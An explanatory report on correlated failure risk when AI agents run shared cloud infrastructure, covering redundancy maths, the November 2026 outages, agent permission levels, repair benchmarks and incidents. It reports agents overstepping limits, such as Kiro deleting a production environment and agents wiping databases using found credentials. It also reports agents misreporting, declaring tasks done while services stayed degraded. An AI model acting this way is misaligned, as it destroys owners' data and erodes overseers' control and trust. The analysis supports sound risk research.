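# Correlated Failure Risk from AI Agents Operating Shared Cloud Infrastructure

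## How cloud services are built and where AI agents come in

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networks over the internet from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Much of the economy runs on these rented machines, and AI agents have begun to take over engineers' work of keeping them running. An AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it take actions as well as answer questions. Many companies' agents use the same few models, and the machines they maintain belong to the same few providers. The concern is correlated failure, which means that failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent. In a bad case, one flaw or event could take down the systems of many organisations in the same hour.

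### Regions, zones and the control plane

A medium-sized online shop might rent its servers, and the database that holds its orders and stock, from a cloud provider and keep everything in one region. A region is a place where the provider clusters its data centres, and AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart. They are far enough apart that one flood, fire or power cut should not hit two of them, but close enough to hold identical copies of data with a delay of a few milliseconds. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* describes much the same arrangement, although some Azure regions have no zones.

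Within a region, the data plane does the work that customers pay for. The shop's servers handle shoppers' requests, and its disks store and return data. The control plane creates, changes and deletes these resources. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, when a customer like the shop requests one new server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, assign a network connection, prepare a disk, issue credentials and apply security rules. The data plane has fewer components, so it is less likely to fail than the control plane.

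The shop stays open when the control plane fails, because servers that are already running keep running, and can even restart, without it. AWS's *Static stability* presents this as a deliberate design. But the shop cannot make changes, such as adding servers for a sale, replacing a dead one or starting new machines in another zone. Since most repairs require changes, a control-plane failure hurts most when something else has already gone wrong.

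### Why engineers keep spare copies

Any server will fail sooner or later, so the shop runs more of them than it needs. Joe Magerramov, an AWS engineer, gives the arithmetic in *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*. Suppose each server has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. If either of two servers can carry the load alone, the shop goes down only when both fail on the same day. The chance of that is 0.01% × 0.01%, or one in a hundred million.

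But the multiplication is valid only if the two servers fail independently. If a power fault in the building stops both of them on one day in ten thousand, the pair is about as likely to fail as a single server was. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Adding a third and fourth server in the same building would not help, because the power fault would stop them too.

Marc Brooker, also of AWS, has put this into a formula. Take N servers, each with availability A, the share of the time that it works, and let any one of them be able to carry the full load. The availability of the whole is then

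1 − (1 − A)^N

which climbs towards 100% very quickly as N grows. Now put all the servers in one data centre with availability D. As Brooker (2023), in *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*, shows, the result becomes

D × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

If each server works 99% of the time and the data centre they share works 99.9% of the time, a service with a copy on each of two servers is available 99.89% of the time. Using a hundred servers raises this to 99.9%, and adding more cannot raise it further because every copy depends on the same data centre.

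Zones exist so that a service can keep running when one of them fails. Suppose the shop needs ten servers at its busiest hour. Twenty servers in one zone would all stop if that zone lost power, but with ten in each of two zones, the shop could lose either zone and still have enough. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* describes a cheaper layout of fifteen servers, five in each of three zones, which leaves ten running after any one zone fails. Moving work from the failed zone to the healthy ones is called failover. AWS advises customers to have the spare servers running beforehand, because launching them during an outage would make the shop's recovery depend on the control plane.

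Power and weather are easier to guard against than the other causes Magerramov lists, which have nothing to do with buildings. The servers all rely on DNS, the directory that turns internet names into addresses. They usually run the same software, with the same bugs and limits. Any person or tool able to act on many servers at once can also break many at once. Early in Magerramov's career, engineers ran commands on every server in parallel without much concern. AWS now treats that as a hazard, and its automatic patching system never works on two zones at the same time. The distance between zones protects the shop from a flood, but a bad instruction sent to all three can still take it down.

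### From scripts to agents

For a long time such instructions came from people, and then increasingly from scripts, which are programs that take fixed actions under fixed conditions. Google's book on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running) describes how database failover became automated. At first, an engineer switches to the standby copy by hand. Later the engineer keeps a script for the job, then colleagues turn it into a general tool, and finally the database detects the fault and switches over on its own. For Google's advertising database, a manual switch took 30 to 90 minutes. Decider, a program the team finished in 2009, did it in under 30 seconds in 95% of cases.

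Scripts can also cause large-scale damage. In one storage cluster at Google, engineers had chosen to leave the first disk of each twelve-disk machine unused. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. It wiped the whole cluster, which held several petabytes of data, and Google avoided losing the data only because it had live copies elsewhere. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a similar accident at Google. An engineer tried to send one rack of content-delivery machines to be erased, but a bug in the query selected every content-delivery machine the company had. Users got slow responses, and the cleanup took two days of manual work. Since a single automated action could cause widespread damage well before AI agents arrived, anyone arguing that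 agents increase the risk needs to explain how.

Unlike scripts, AI agents choose which action to take. Suppose an online shop's checkout slows down. The shop's script restarts the server if memory use stays above 90% for five minutes, whatever the cause. An agent that receives the same alert can read the logs, find that a new version of the payment code went live ten minutes earlier, and then restart the server, add more servers, undo the release or send shoppers to another zone. Nobody specified in advance which of these it would do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. According to the paper, the drawback of solution autonomy is that the agent's actions can be unexpected.

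Google's AI Operator is a working example. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, explain how it responds when an alert comes in:

- It runs several investigations in parallel, forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them.
- It selects a remedy. For critical operations a person has to approve the remedy; for minor incidents the agent carries it out alone.
- It waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the incident continues, it investigates again and looks for a different remedy.
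- If it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident and its notes to an engineer.

The system has run on thousands of incidents, and AWS and Microsoft offer their customers agents for similar work. Google built it partly because AI now speeds up writing software. The company expects up to four times as many changes to its code, and human reviewers and fixed automation cannot keep pace. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues also warn that an agent's blast radius, meaning how much one action or fault can damage, may be far larger than a human operator's, and that the damage may spread much faster.

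The risk of correlated failure also depends on where the decision comes from. The automation that wiped the storage cluster existed only at Google. The shop wrote its own restart rule, and a bank in the same region has other rules with other mistakes. Companies have long shared tools for writing such rules, but each has written its own. An agent's diagnosis, by contrast, comes largely from its model, and the shop and the bank may well be renting the same one. Agents that share a model or another component form a fleet, whichever organisations run them, and a flaw in that component is present throughout the fleet.

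The shop and the bank give their agents different instructions, permissions and data, which may make the agents behave differently even though they share a model. An agent that investigates before it acts might also have noticed that those twelve-disk machines were full of data. How similarly the agents behave in practice has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the shared model alone.

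### The argument in six premises

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the most prominent statement of the general concern. It warns that widespread reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure" because a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it, and that even models from separate developers may share weaknesses. It also notes that agents with the same underlying model or the same tools may fail together, though it found the evidence for this from deployed systems still limited as of February 2026.

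*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gave an economic reason to expect AI agents to fail together. The best models cost so much to build that only a few companies can build them, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which concludes that a business with several AI providers may still see them fail at the same time, because the systems often share infrastructure and data. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that the United States is adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than it can guard against the risks.

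Applied to agents that operate cloud systems, the concern becomes an argument with six premises:

1. AI agents can change production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.
2. Agents tend to make the same mistakes.
3. Some events, such as a faulty update to a shared model, reach many agents at once.
4. The systems that agents change rest on a few cloud providers.
5. Faults spread from one system to others, and recovery is slow.
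6. AI developers are among the organisations that depend on these systems.

The conclusion is that one fault could disable many organisations together, including some of the companies that build the agents.

Each premise can be false while the other five are true, so each needs its own test. If agents only propose changes and people check the proposals properly, a mistake common to all the agents never reaches the shop. If agents share weaknesses but nothing triggers them at the same moment, the shop and the bank have ordinary outages at different times. If customers were spread over many providers, the failure of one provider would leave most customers unaffected.

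The harm from a shared fault depends on how far it spreads and how quickly systems recover. If failover works and repairs take minutes, the fault is only a nuisance. But failover can also spread the problem by overloading the backup. When Magerramov lost a home internet connection and switched to a mobile one, the neighbours had done the same, and the mobile network was slowing down under the load. Many organisations could fail together even if AI developers were unaffected. If AI developers were affected too, they might have to correct a faulty model while their own systems were down.

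The scale of a failure also depends on whose agent makes the mistake. If the provider's own agent damages the control plane of the shop's region, the shop, the bank and every other customer there lose the ability to make changes. One agent is enough to cause this, whether or not it resembles other agents. The shop's agent, by contrast, normally has permission to change only what the shop rents. Customers' agents could cause a failure on the same scale only if a large number of them went wrong in a similar way at about the same time. That risk depends almost entirely on how alike their mistakes are and on what could trigger them together.

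## What makes several failures one common-mode failure

Suppose two of the shop's servers stop on the same afternoon. The engineers can see that the servers failed together, but they also need to know why, because the cause determines what would have helped.

Several failures are one common-mode failure when they share a cause and none of them causes another. Suppose two servers crash after installing the same faulty update. Neither would have crashed without the update, and each would have crashed even if the other had kept running.

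In a cascading failure, one server's failure causes the next. For example, a disk wears out in one server, its shoppers move to the other, and the extra load stops that one as well. The worn disk led to both failures, but a larger second server could have handled the extra shoppers and kept running, though its size would not have protected it from the faulty update.

The two failures may also be a coincidence. Perhaps a disk wore out in one server and, an hour later, an engineer mistyped a command on the other. Preventing either accident would have saved only one server.

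A single point of failure is a part of a system, not an event. If both servers keep their orders in one database with no standby copy, the database is a single point of failure even while it is working. If it fails, the shop closes although neither server is broken.

Whether an event is common-mode depends on which failures one counts. When a region's control plane fails, the provider has one failure, but its customers may have thousands, all from the same cause. For the risk from AI agents, the failures to count are mainly those of the organisations that depend on the cloud. Some events combine common-mode and cascading failure. A faulty update might crash half of a shop's servers, and their load might then crash the rest.

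Correlated failure is a broader, statistical term that covers both common-mode and cascading failures, so a high correlation doesn't show which kind occurred.

Nuclear engineers, who usually say "common-cause failure", distinguish the cause from the coupling, which is whatever lets one cause reach several components. They look for coupling in shared design, hardware, installation, maintenance and surroundings. Suppose the shop's agent and the bank's agent run on the same model, which wrongly treats a certain database as safe to restart while it is copying data. The error is the cause, and the shared model is the coupling. The developer could prevent the joint failure by correcting the error, or the bank could prevent it by switching to a model without the error.

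### The beta-factor model

A nuclear plant has several pumps for one job for the same reason that the shop has several servers. To estimate how much protection the extra pumps give, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also suggests. Let each copy of a component fail with probability p over some period. The model assumes that a fraction β of those failures come from a shared cause that stops every copy at once. The rest come from causes that stop one copy only, independently of the others. The all-fail rate, meaning the share of cases in which every copy fails together, is then approximately

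βp + ((1 − β)p)^N

for N copies. Take p = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each copy fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.009. Two copies fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. If they were independent, the figure would be 0.0001, so a shared cause behind only a tenth of failures makes the loss of both copies almost eleven times as likely.

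| Copies | All-fail rate if independent | All-fail rate with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

If copies fail independently, adding a third makes total failure a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, adding a third reduces the risk by only about 7%, and further copies do almost nothing, because the probability that all copies fail can't drop below βp. Brooker's formula for servers in one data centre has the same kind of limit, with the building as the shared cause. Reducing β works much better than adding copies. With β = 0.05, two copies fail together with probability 0.00059, which is lower than any number of copies can achieve with β = 0.1.

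The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always stops every copy. Someone may halt a bad update after it reaches two zones, leaving the third running. Engineers also have to decide which components belong to one group. They usually group components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and analysts often treat everything in a group as identical. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, have warned that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead to overestimates of the risk, especially uncertainties in choosing groups and in treating causes that affect more than one reactor unit.

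The shop's agent and the bank's agent share a model but not their instructions, so an analyst who treats them as identical will probably overstate how often they fail together. Treating them as independent because they belong to different companies ignores the coupling between them. Choosing a sensible value of β would require records of how such agents fail, or experiments that give many agents the same task.

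### The part of an error that averaging can't remove

The beta-factor model deals with components that either work or fail. Agents can also be wrong by degrees, for example by asking for too many servers. If a thousand companies in one region each use an agent to decide how many servers to request, the provider has to supply the total. Some agents will ask for too many and others for too few, and the provider would like these errors to cancel out.

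How far they cancel depends on their correlation. Suppose there are N agents, each agent's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. That gives N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Taking the average divides the errors by N and therefore the variance by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

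As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. When ρ is positive, each agent's error can be treated as the sum of its own separate error, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and an error that all the agents share, with variance ρσ². The separate errors tend to cancel in the average, but the shared error is the same for every agent, so averaging doesn't reduce it however many agents there are.

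Even a small correlation matters in a large group. Suppose each of the thousand agents misses the right number of servers by about 10 (the standard deviation, so σ² = 100). The total is typically wrong by about 320 servers if the errors are independent, and by about 3,200 if ρ = 0.1. Someone comparing two agents would hardly notice a correlation of 0.1 in their errors, but the provider would need roughly ten times as much spare capacity to be equally safe.

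The formula is an old result from portfolio theory. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models that trade in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that was a straightforward response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010, about half.

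A shared tendency isn't always harmful. In market simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when the researchers gave every agent the same misleading commentary, the result reversed. With only language models trading, prices strayed from true values five to seven times as far as in the baseline. The researchers leave open whether the same happens outside finance.

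### Why comparing agents in pairs is not enough

The usual way to measure how alike agents are is to compare them two at a time. This gives the correlation ρ, which is enough for the variance formula but not for finding the all-fail rate of three or more agents.

Suppose agents A, B and C each fail on half of their tasks. Any two of them fail together on a quarter of tasks, as two independent agents would, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three are independent, they all fail together on 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of tasks. But C's failures could also depend on what A and B do jointly. The table shows two ways this could happen, and its four rows are equally likely.

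| A | B | C, if it fails when A and B have the same result | C, if it fails when A and B have different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | fails | works |
| works | fails | works | fails |
| fails | works | works | fails |
| fails | fails | fails | works |

Suppose A and B each fail half the time, independently of each other. If C fails whenever A and B have the same result, all three fail together a quarter of the time, but if C fails whenever their results differ, the three never fail together. In both versions, C fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time. A tester who looked only at pairs could not tell the two versions apart, or tell either from full independence.

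*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses these two extremes to prove that no pairwise statistic can determine the all-fail rate of three or more models. The mathematics is classical, as the paper acknowledges, but it matters to anyone trying to limit the risk by choosing agents with low pairwise correlations. If a company uses three agents so that at least one will get a decision right, all three could fail together on a quarter of tasks or never, and every pairwise test would give the same results in both cases.

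The same gap appears in more realistic cases. Suppose every agent gets the same 5% of tasks wrong, and each errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two agents are both wrong on 8.8% of tasks, three are all wrong on 5.8%, and ten are all wrong on almost exactly 5%. Adding agents can't bring this rate below 5%, because every agent fails on those same tasks. This is very close to the beta-factor model, in which a shared cause stops every copy.

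If an analyst knows only how often each agent fails and how often each pair fails together, a standard choice is a Gaussian copula, which links the agents through a factor that follows a bell curve. The copula matches the pairs exactly, but its predicted all-fail rate falls towards zero as the group grows, while the true rate stays at 5%, so the estimate gets worse as the group becomes large enough to matter. Chen found this kind of excess over the predicted rate in the answers of real models. The analyst can correct for it by giving all the agents the same tasks and counting how often they all fail together.

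### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a few days of each other, and many people online blamed AI agents. Four of the outages drew the most attention:

- On 12 November, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed for nearly a day. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, puts the number of users without email at 450 million. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made its gateway servers stop responding under heavy load.
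- On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. A newly installed router had overwhelmed the agency's network, according to Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*.
- On 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble with online banking. The bank blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks.
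- On the same day, United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use for about 30 minutes. The airline gave no cause beyond a technology problem.

These four outages are one common-mode failure only if removing a single cause would have prevented all of them. The public explanations don't identify such a cause. According to Microsoft, its defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows, so it can't explain a router problem at an FAA site in Arkansas. United's explanation is too vague to test. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication of a link between the outages. Microsoft also said that AI or agents did not cause its outage.

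The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024 would pass the test, because it crashed computers at many organisations that had nothing else in common. Microsoft's outage also passes if we count servers instead of companies. Its gateway servers had the same defect and met the same heavy load, although traffic moving from failed servers to healthy ones then worsened the outage. Overlap in time proves little on its own, including for the AI services whose outages overlapped on 3 September 2026.

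### Did AI contribute to the outages?

The outages could also be related in a weaker way, through a shared rush to patch software. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers can use them. Each fix changes a working system and can break something. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the outages happened because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a newspaper report in which experts gave the same explanation for most of the failures.

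If Clayton is right, AI raised every organisation's chance of an outage in the same few weeks, but each outage had its own immediate cause. The failures would be correlated without being common-mode, since no single patch caused them all.

The details support this explanation only in some cases. It fits best at the National Security Agency, where an internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November. Clayton said some systems there did not restart after being patched following an alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP. Microsoft's defect also arrived in a fix, which the company began installing over the summer, but it did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase did not say whether a patch had introduced its bug. The FAA's trouble began with a new router, not a security patch.

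*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), an Axios article, collected experts' conflicting views on how much AI was to blame for the outages. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, had suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, disagreed, saying that the outages were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known for decades, had very little in common, and had nothing to do with using AI to write or release code. The security technologist Bruce Schneier added that people see patterns whether or not they exist.

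David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, was more worried. He said companies are pushing complex systems to run faster and more cheaply while removing the tests, cross-checks and safeguards that would catch mistakes. His view is compatible with much of what Fong-Jones said, because cascading failures can be old and still become more common when companies test less. AI could add to the problem even if it wrote none of the faulty code, because it produces more changes than human reviewers can check carefully.

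If AI has made outages more frequent, counts of outages should eventually show it. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November. This was the highest weekly total in a year, according to figures its parent company, Ookla, gave to Walker. Yet the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. The number of reports depends on how many people an outage affects, so one failure of a popular email service can produce more reports than several smaller outages.

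A cluster of outages is also less surprising than it feels. Suppose that major outages occur independently at a steady rate of five every 30 days. The expected number in a week is λ = 5 × 7/30, or about 1.17. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting independent events, gives the chance of three or more in a week as

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.113

or about one week in nine. That is roughly six such weeks a year with no common cause at all. Even in a month with only three major outages, all three would fall within seven days of each other about 14% of the time. John Herrman of *New York* magazine, whom Mathis quotes, called the cluster a probable "lumpy coincidence", and the arithmetic makes that a reasonable description.

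The same arithmetic limits how much AI could have raised the rate of major outages that month. If hurried patching had doubled the rate to ten every 30 days, the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been about 1%. If it had raised the rate from five to six, the chance would have been about 15%, so one month of Downdetector's counts can't rule out an increase that small.

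## What AI agents may change in production, and what has gone wrong

Outage counts are not enough to determine how much AI agents add to the risk, but it is possible to check what companies allow the agents to do. A mistake that every agent makes is harmless if none of them can change a live system. By late 2026, the main cloud providers sold agents that could make such changes, usually with a person's approval and sometimes without it.

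### Four levels of permission

If the online shop's checkout slows down again, the permission level the shop has chosen determines what its agent can do about it.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Read only | Read logs and settings, and report a likely cause |
| Propose a change | Write the fix, which engineers review and release in the usual way |
| Apply after approval | Carry out the fix itself once a person approves it |
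| Apply alone | Carry out the fix at once and report afterwards |

AWS's operations agent moved up this scale in 2026. AWS launched it as DevOps Agent and now calls it Ops Agent. AWS's early documentation told customers to give it read-only permissions. Customers who wanted a fix could pass its findings to Kiro, AWS's coding agent. In a setup that AWS describes, Kiro writes and submits the fix, and a developer has to approve it before release. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, the operations agent gained the ability to make changes itself, which customers have to switch on. The agent proposes an exact operation and the steps to reverse it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until someone approves.

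In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the new feature on a demonstration system. After Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added a missing network route and the application recovered. In another trial, the agent planned to restore a deleted firewall rule but could not, because AWS had not put that operation on its list of supported actions. The standard permissions that AWS supplies cover almost everything except identities and credentials, but they only set the maximum the agent can be allowed. For each approved action, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation. The agent also will not delete resources, even if a person approves it.

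Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent can operate at the highest level. According to Microsoft, it can run any command that Azure's command-line tool accepts. Customers set permissions, which determine which resources the agent can reach, and a "run mode", which determines whether it has to ask before acting. The agent waits for approval in Review mode, the default for incidents, while in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports what it did. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, even an agent with read-only permissions can ask a user for temporary access to make a change.

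Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems. It also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the kinds of incident where people consistently approve them. That is sensible for routine faults, but a few weeks of them reveal little about how the agent would handle a rare one, and an event that hits many companies at once is likely to be rare.

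### How many companies use them

Microsoft has published the most specific figures, which cover its own use. At the product's general release, Microsoft was running more than 1,300 of these agents across its services. It credited them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents and saving engineers more than 20,000 hours.

Engineers normally use "mitigate" to mean stopping the harm to users, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. Microsoft's announcement doesn't define the word. It also doesn't report how many incidents the agent handled alone, how serious the incidents were, or how often the agent failed or made things worse. If all the saved hours came from those 35,000 incidents, the saving averaged about 34 minutes per incident, which suggests that most were fairly routine. The figures are good evidence that Microsoft uses agents heavily in operations, but they don't measure how often the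 agents succeed.

Independent figures are scarce. AWS cites a July 2026 survey by the research firm IDC in which 95% of enterprises had at least one agent-enabled workflow in production, but this covers agents for any purpose. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes agents taking on incident command, which means coordinating the response to an outage, and helping small teams find causes and patch faster. AWS names United Airlines, T-Mobile and Capital One among the users of its agent. Their endorsements are about finding the causes of problems, not making changes, and T-Mobile was still piloting the product. The most relevant figure here would be the number of companies that let agents change production systems without approval, but there seems to be no public count.

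### How well agents repair systems

Researchers test operations agents by breaking a realistic system and asking the agent to fix it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 such problems, using models from early 2026. The agents found the cause in 38% to 73% of runs and repaired the system in 40% to 79%, depending on the agent and model.

Agents did much worse on unfamiliar failures. The three best agents both diagnosed and repaired the fault about 60% of the time on problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 15% to 28% of the time on 13 problems of new kinds. In one of the new problems, a disk returned intermittent errors. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk. Agents also sometimes repaired a system after getting the cause wrong, because a standard remedy happened to work or because they kept trying.

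Newer models do better, though not reliably. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, and the best configuration succeeded 64% of the time. Averaged across each model's settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. To count as a success, a repair had to restore service under continuing traffic, survive a restart and stay within the permitted scope.

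The agents' failures are better evidence of the danger than their scores. In 448 of the 1,948 failed trials, the agent changed a setting the task did not allow it to change. In 756, it declared the job finished while the service was still performing badly. Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but passed only 59% of those. In the rest, many stopped before the system had recovered, and some spoiled a setting they had already fixed.

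Fu and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks, but they cite DBA-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93% of scenarios, compared with 18% for the best automated system. They also cite an experiment by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents given vague instructions exceeded their authority in 56% to 68% of runs.

All of these tests give the agent one incident at a time, but in a large outage many things break together and the alarms overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by injecting about sixty faults in an hour, so that around six were active at any moment. The scoring gave equal weight to linking the right alarms to a fault, locating its cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41 out of 100. The agents almost never completed a repair in the four to twelve minutes that each fault lasted,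 though this was a harsh deadline. Even so, agents that cope well with single faults may be much less useful in a widespread outage.

### The Cost Explorer disruption

The best-known production failure involving an agent occurred in mid-December 2025, when AWS customers in one of its two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that shows their spending. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make some changes. Kiro decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

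Amazon rejected the newspaper's interpretation. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. The disruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

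The two accounts can be reconciled. Amazon did not deny, in its published reply or its comments to reporters, that Kiro was involved, but it called the involvement a coincidence. Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, but so was Kiro's choice of repair, because either tighter permissions or a smaller repair would have prevented the outage. Amazon's remedy fits both explanations. It made peer review mandatory for access to production, which puts a second person between the agent and the live system.

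The case also shows that an agent's official permission level can differ from its real one. Kiro is at "apply after approval" by default, but it was effectively at "apply alone" because it had a broad role and engineers let it work without intervening.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times about another outage, this one involving Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

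### The dispute over "Gen-AI assisted changes"

A similar argument followed in March 2026 over several outages of Amazon's shopping website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a "deep dive" meeting that Amazon held after the outages. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said the meeting was a regular weekly one. It acknowledged that one incident had involved AI but said the cause was unrelated to AI. According to the company, its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

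The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. An AI-assisted change may be code that a person asked for, checked and released, which gives the AI much less authority than Kiro had in December. But that check helps only if the person reviews the code carefully, and an anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so much that they stopped reviewing the code at all. If that is common, an agent that can only propose changes has more influence over production than its permissions suggest.

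Amazon's leaders also wanted 80% of developers to use AI tools such as Kiro every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Amazon's revised guidelines put results for customers ahead of how much AI its engineers use.

### Deleted databases and a lost television season

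Smaller organisations have suffered worse losses, in two cases because an agent mistook a live system for a disposable one. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates. The agent deleted the network, the services and a database holding years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and told Nolan that others should learn from the episode and build safeguards into their work. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 confused a developer's production environment with a test environment and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

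In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and the model as Claude Opus. According to Smith, the agent was doing a routine task when it found a credential in the company's code. It used the credential to reach the production database, and the backups were lost too. Nobody had deliberately given the agent that access, so a list of the permissions PocketOS meant to grant would not have revealed the risk.

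In the most recent prominent case, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show in October (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) adds that the agent had been given access to the production server and that the deletion erased months of work.

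Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection against it. The count also can't be converted to an accident rate without the number of agents in use. People and scripts delete databases too, but those accidents get less news coverage.

### Why the damage stayed local

Each of these failures affected one organisation, or one service in one region. This is partly because cloud providers deliberately keep customers' accounts separate, and that separation appears to have held in every case.

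It doesn't protect customers from a provider's own agent. In December, Kiro was working in a single region on a service that few customers need from hour to hour. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the engineer's permissions were limited to that service and region or whether Kiro had no reason to touch anything else. Two months earlier, a bug in AWS's ordinary automation software had contributed to a 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. An agent that controlled an equally central system could do comparable damage on its own.

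The accidents involving customers' agents were spread over about five months. Grigorev, PocketOS and the developer in July were all using Claude models when they lost production databases, and each accident grew out of one person's task on one day. A weakness shared by many agents would produce this pattern if nothing triggered it everywhere at once. The pattern could equally reflect how many programmers use Claude, since Google's scripts wiped working machines long before language models existed. Three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

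Nothing in these incidents would have stopped other companies' agents from making the same mistake on the same day. Human approval would help, but less than one might hope. If agents at a thousand companies propose the same faulty repair and each company's engineer has a 90% chance of rejecting it, about a hundred companies still apply it. The true number could be much higher, because the engineers would be reading similar explanations from similar agents and might find them convincing for the same reasons. Approval does slow the repair's spread, since engineers respond at different times, and the first companies to apply it may discover the problem before the rest approve it.

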